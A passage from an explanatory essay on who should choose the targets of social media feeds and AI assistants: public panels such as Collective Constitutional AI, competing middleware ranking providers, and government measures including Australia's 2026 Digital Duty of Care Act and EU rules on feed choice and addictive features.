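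Four participants produced something close to an engagement ranking. Two did so deliberately, reasoning as a company that wants to hold people's attention would. The other two wanted an educational and trustworthy feed but didn't know which outlets were reliable. So a person can sincerely want accuracy without being able to specify it. Some participants suggested an option to sort posts by reliability, which would help, but somebody would have to rate the outlets. In this study, two outside organisations, NewsGuard and Media Bias/Fact Check, provided the ratings.

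### A panel of the public decides

A panel can give people the time and information that a user in a hurry lacks. It can also represent those who never open a settings menu, and even people who don't use the product but live with its effects. Stray (2020), in *Aligning AI Optimization to Community Well-Being*, proposes four steps:

1. Identify the community that the system affects, and involve it.
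2. Choose a useful measure of its wellbeing.
3. Make that measure a goal for managers, part of what the algorithm aims at, or both.
4. Evaluate the results and adapt.

Managers can make changes that no ranking score would produce, such as replacing a personalised feed with a list of recent posts. Giving managers the goal may therefore matter as much as changing the algorithm.

Facebook went straight to the later steps with "meaningful social interactions". Stray recounts that Facebook told investors in 2018 it had for years asked a panel of thousands of people which content they found most meaningful. This survey asked people what they liked, but didn't let them decide whether interaction should be the goal or how many points a comment should earn. Stray leaves open how best to involve a community.

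Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, tried one method on a language model in 2023. Huang, Siddarth and colleagues describe it in *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024):

1. The organisers recruited about 1,000 American adults, chosen to resemble the population in age, gender, income and region.
2. Participants used Polis, an online tool for large-group discussion, to vote on statements about how an AI should behave and to add their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, or more than 30 each.
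3. Software grouped people who voted alike. It found two main groups.
4. The organisers kept statements that had strong support in both groups, removed duplicates and rewrote the rest as principles.
5. Anthropic trained a model on the principles. The model criticised and revised its own answers in light of them, then judged which of two answers fitted a principle better. Those judgements supplied the reward signal.

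The fourth step protects minorities by multiplying the groups' levels of agreement instead of counting heads. Suppose 800 people fall into group A and 200 into group B, and they vote on two statements:

| Statement | Agreement in A | Agreement in B | Agreement overall | A × B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The AI should always be encouraging" | 90% | 40% | 80% | 0.36 |
| "The AI should admit when it is unsure" | 70% | 65% | 69% | 0.455 |

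A simple majority vote would favour encouragement because group A is much larger. Multiplying ranks the second statement first, since both groups can accept it.

The model trained on the public's principles showed less bias on nine social dimensions than one trained on a constitution Anthropic wrote, and did equally well on tests of language and mathematics. Like the flourishing benchmarks, these tests assessed the models' answers, not their effects on users.

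Keeping only statements with broad support also leaves out many of the questions that most need an answer. The groups disagreed, for example, about whether an AI should put individual liberty ahead of collective welfare, so the constitution doesn't settle that question. A panel on personal advice might endorse both honesty and kindness, then split over what to do when the two conflict. The developer's staff would have to decide those cases, much as they do now.

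Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, designed a procedure to deal with such conflicts directly. They tried it with 500 Americans on three divisive questions, including what an assistant should tell a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. A chatbot interviewed each participant about what the assistant should pay attention to, such as the girl's own sense of what matters to her, and wrote up the answer as a value. Participants then read short stories about people who moved from relying on one value to another, and judged whether each person had become wiser. These judgements link the values into a "moral graph", in which the values that many people consider wiser rank highest.

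Eighty-nine percent of participants thought the final graph was fair, even if their own value hadn't come out on top. Values from people with relevant experience, such as women who had sought advice about abortion, often rose in the graph without anyone naming those people as experts. This is encouraging because it suggests that participants learned from one another, rather than the larger group outvoting the smaller one. But a language model conducted the interviews and wrote the stories, and a well-told story can make almost any change look like growth. The trial also produced only a graph, so it doesn't show how a model trained on one would behave.

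Critics can fairly question a panel's authority when the company chooses the topic and decides what to do with the recommendations. In 2024 Anthropic added one principle from the public exercise, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution for its Claude 3 models, but it still writes the constitution itself. And a thousand Americans can't speak for users in Lagos or Jakarta. Defenders can reply that company staff are even less representative. A company could also commit in advance to adopting the panel's recommendations or publishing a reason for each one it rejects. The public could then judge whether it kept that commitment, although the only penalty for breaking it would be damage to the company's reputation.

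Panels seem best suited to setting the default target for users who haven't chosen their own. A panel could decide how much weight a feed should give to friends' posts and to educational videos, and a user who disagreed could change the setting. A bad decision by the panel would then harm individual users much less.

### Independent providers compete

In 2020 a Stanford working group led by the political scientist Francis Fukuyama proposed that outside organisations rank people's feeds. Under this arrangement, often called "middleware", the platform stores and delivers the posts, and the user picks a provider to order them. A church, a newspaper or a university could offer a ranking. Providers would represent the users who chose them, and would lose those users if they served them badly.

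Bluesky already works partly this way. When someone opens a custom feed, the app requests a list of posts from the provider's server, which returns their identifiers in order. The app then fetches and displays the posts. Whoever runs the server sets the ranking rule, so one provider can rank by date and another by a model's prediction of how worthwhile people would find each post. The extension in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge did something similar without the platforms' help.

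Privacy is the hardest problem for this approach. If someone chooses an outside service to rank their Facebook feed, the service needs to read their friends' posts, and those friends haven't agreed to it. Restricting the service to public posts would avoid this but leave out much of what people go to Facebook for. The service could instead send its ranking rule to the platform or to the user's phone, so that it never receives the posts. This would protect the friends, but the rule would have to be simple enough to run there. If it ran on the platform's servers, the service would also depend on a company it competes with.

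Running a language model over dozens of posts each time a person opens an app also costs money, and a provider that pays for it with adverts will want people to scroll for longer. Subscriptions avoid this incentive but exclude people who can't or won't pay. Users may also freely choose providers who flatter their politics, but other people would have to live with the effects on elections.

The Prosocial Ranking Challenge showed that well-intentioned rankings don't necessarily benefit people. One advantage of a market in rankings is that several providers can fail without everyone suffering the same mistake. But users will struggle to tell which providers have failed, just as people didn't notice the apparent harm from hiding toxic posts. Providers that want credit for improving people's lives will have to run trials and publish the results.

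Laukkonen and colleagues apply a similar idea to AI, calling for "polycentric" oversight by many legitimate bodies. For an assistant, a medical association could set standards for health advice, a teachers' organisation could write the instructions for a homework mode, and religious communities could advise on questions about their own faiths. Each would know its subject better than a general panel of a thousand people.

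Conversations don't divide so neatly, though. A fasting diabetic's question falls under both the doctors' standard and the mosque's, and somebody has to decide which applies. The developer still trains the underlying model, so outside bodies could only adjust a product whose main behaviour was already fixed. They could also make it worse, as HumaneBench's tests with harmful instructions suggest. Letting many organisations give instructions is much safer if there is a minimum standard that none of them can override, which is one of the more convincing reasons to involve the state.

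### Governments decide

A government represents citizens, including those who never use the product, and it can compel a company to act. So far governments have mostly given users choices or prohibited particular harms, without requiring companies to adopt a target. The table shows the situation in early December 2026.

| Measure | Status | Effect on feeds |
|---|---|---|
| Australia's Digital Duty of Care Act | Passed on 25 November 2026, with a 12-month transition | Lets people choose their default feed, and makes services reduce foreseeable harms |
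| EU Digital Services Act | In force | Makes large platforms offer a feed not based on profiling |
| EU Digital Fairness Act | Proposed on 11 November 2026 | Would let people turn off addictive features |
| Knight-Georgetown proposal | Published in March 2025, no legal force | Would have platforms aim at long-term value to users |

#### Australia's prompt

Under the plan in the Prime Minister of Australia's *My feed, My Way* (2026), social media platforms must send new and existing users over 16 a notification offering a choice of two default feeds. One includes personalised recommendations, and the other shows only the friends and creators a person follows. Platforms must also keep the chosen default on later visits, because an app can offer a "Following" tab and still open on recommendations. According to GeekRadar's *Australia’s online safety vote puts the default social feed in users’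 hands* (2026), Parliament has given the communications minister power to specify which services must offer the choice and how the controls work.

Asking every user to choose answers much of the objection that few people look for settings. Pearlman (2026) reports in *Australia unveils landmark Bill to let social media users opt out* that most experts would have gone further and made recommendations opt-in. That would probably move many more people to a feed of accounts they follow, but mostly because people tend to keep the default. The result of a prompt depends more on what people prefer.

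Angus, Burgess and Third (2026), in *Australia Wants an Off Switch for 'The Algorithm.' That's the Wrong Fix*, object that algorithms aren't the problem in themselves. The off switch does offer only a narrow choice, since it lets users decide which accounts fill the feed but not what target the ranking serves. Someone who likes discovering new creators, but wants the platform to rank by what people find worthwhile instead of what keeps them watching, can't select that option. The law also provides for "user empowerment tools" more generally, so a future minister might be able to require platforms to offer it.

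#### What happens without recommendations?

While the government was consulting on the draft in September 2026, Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, told Australian journalists that engagement can fall by up to 50% when people switch to a chronological feed, and that satisfaction scores drop sharply. He said that companies, brands and publishers overwhelm such a feed with posts. Constantin (2026), in *Instagram’s head says engagement falls by half without the algorithm*, replies that legislators consider heavy use the harm, so Mosseri's warning describes the outcome they want. Constantin accepts that brands crowding out friends is a real problem, but blames Instagram, whose ranking rewarded professional accounts for posting so much.

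This reply addresses engagement but not the fall in satisfaction, which matters to anyone who thinks satisfaction is the right target. Other evidence partly supports Mosseri. Facebook users hid more posts when a researcher almost entirely switched off their ranking, and people in the Twitter audit slightly preferred the ranked tweets overall, though they did not prefer the ranked political tweets.

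Mosseri's figures may still be a poor guide to the effects of the Australian law. The law doesn't require chronological order, so Instagram could show only followed accounts and put close friends above brands. The people who choose that feed will also differ from the average user. If his figures come from tests in which Instagram assigned people to a chronological feed, the figures include many people who never wanted one. Anyone who dislikes the new feed can switch back, and if most people do, the law will have affected Instagram very little. If many stay even though they rate individual posts lower, they may value the time they save.

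A feed that people use less isn't necessarily better. Guess and colleagues moved consenting Facebook and Instagram users to chronological feeds for three months around the 2020 American election (*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, 2023). These users spent much less time on the platforms but saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources, and their political attitudes didn't detectably change.

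#### Is it censorship?

The Australian Act also requires services, including games and AI chatbots, to reduce foreseeable risks of serious harm, with fines of up to A$109.2 million or 5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. According to Information Age's *Digital Duty of Care could cost Big Tech billions* (2026), a deal with the Greens added the larger penalty and a right for individuals to sue. ABC News' *Australia passes online safety law* (2026) reports that the opposition leader, Angus Taylor, called the bill "a blank check for political censorship", and that the American ambassador warned that vaguely defined harms and large fines would push platforms to remove lawful speech.

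The charge has little force against the feed choice, which treats all opinions alike. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the choice was about "giving people control", not government. The charge has more force against other parts of the law, such as the requirement that services protect under-18s from content that promotes hostile ideas about women and gender equality. Many parents will welcome this requirement, but it means the government is judging ideas, and a cautious company may remove a good deal of legitimate argument.

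Supporters can point out that an independent commissioner enforces the law and a court sets any penalty. Voters can also elect a government that will change the law, and Taylor has promised to repeal it if his party wins in 2028. Users have no such power over a ranking formula. But the promise also shows the weakness of letting the state set a target, since a company might rebuild its feed around one government's idea of wellbeing and have to start again after an election.

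#### Europe's right to switch things off

EU users have had a similar choice since 2024, when the Digital Services Act began to require platforms to let them turn off profiling. Regulators have complained that platforms don't make this easy enough, according to *Австралія запровадила нові правила вибору користувачів для алгоритмів соціальних мереж* ("Australia introduces new rules on user choice for social media algorithms") (Sizov, 2026). In October 2025 a Dutch court ordered Meta to change Facebook and Instagram after a digital rights group, Bits of Freedom, complained that the apps kept returning people to the recommended feed after they had chosen a different one.

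The proposed Digital Fairness Act would go beyond ranking by letting people disable addictive features such as endless scrolling (The Brussels Times, *European Commission to better protect consumers from online scams*, 2026). Large-scale cases could bring fines of up to 6% of annual turnover (Kitson, *EU to make addictive app features easier to switch off*, 2026). *The Digital Fairness Act* (EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, 2026) sets out the proposal, which may change considerably because the European Parliament and the member states' governments have yet to take positions on it.

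In *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), an adviser at the campaign group European Digital Rights, objects that it leaves too much of the work to users. This is probably right, because if endless scrolling stays on until people find the switch, most will keep it, including many who would have been happier without it. Turning it off by default would help them and only slightly inconvenience those who like it. This seems mildly paternalistic, since anyone could turn it back on in a few seconds.

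The Commission's impact assessment estimates that the measures could prevent €13.7 billion a year in harm to consumers, including the value of lost time. To price that time, officials need some view of which hours people would rather have spent elsewhere. So even a law that only offers choices depends on a judgement about when use becomes waste. Economists made a similar judgement when they used people's time limits to estimate the cost of overuse.

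#### A target written into policy

The Knight-Georgetown Institute comes closest to naming a target. It proposes that platforms serve people's deliberative, forward-looking aspirations, and leaves each platform to decide how. It treats the choices people make in settings as the best evidence of these aspirations. When people haven't made such choices, platforms could look at which accounts they follow, survey a sample of users, or predict how users who weren't surveyed would have answered. They could also ask small groups of users to deliberate and apply the results to everyone. As a check, outsiders would survey people about regret and loss of self-control.

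This target is closer to reflective satisfaction than to flourishing, since the standard remains the user's own. It therefore mostly avoids the charge of imposing values, but it would be hard to enforce. A platform could cite the accounts people follow as proof of what they value, and a regulator would have trouble showing that it was wrong, even though someone may have followed a celebrity gossip account six years ago and regretted most of its posts since. The outside survey is more promising as a legal requirement, because the platform doesn't write the questions and can't choose which results to publish. A rise in regret wouldn't prove which change had caused it, but it would give the regulator a reason to ask for the company's experiments.

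#### What would a choice look like for an assistant?

None of these rules gives users of an assistant a choice comparable to Australia's choice of feed, such as a prompt asking what the assistant should aim at. The Australian Act does protect under-18s from addictive features in chatbots, and the EU proposal covers AI agents that act on people's behalf.

A comparable rule could require developers to ask new users a few short questions: whether the assistant should tell them when it thinks they are wrong, whether they usually want a task done for them or want to learn how to do it, and whether it should raise goals they have mentioned before. The answers could become standing instructions, and the assistant could ask again every few months in case they are out of date. A public panel could choose the settings for the many people who would skip the questions. The developer would still have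 to train a model that can follow either answer to each question, including an instruction to disagree with someone who would have given it a thumbs-up for agreeing.
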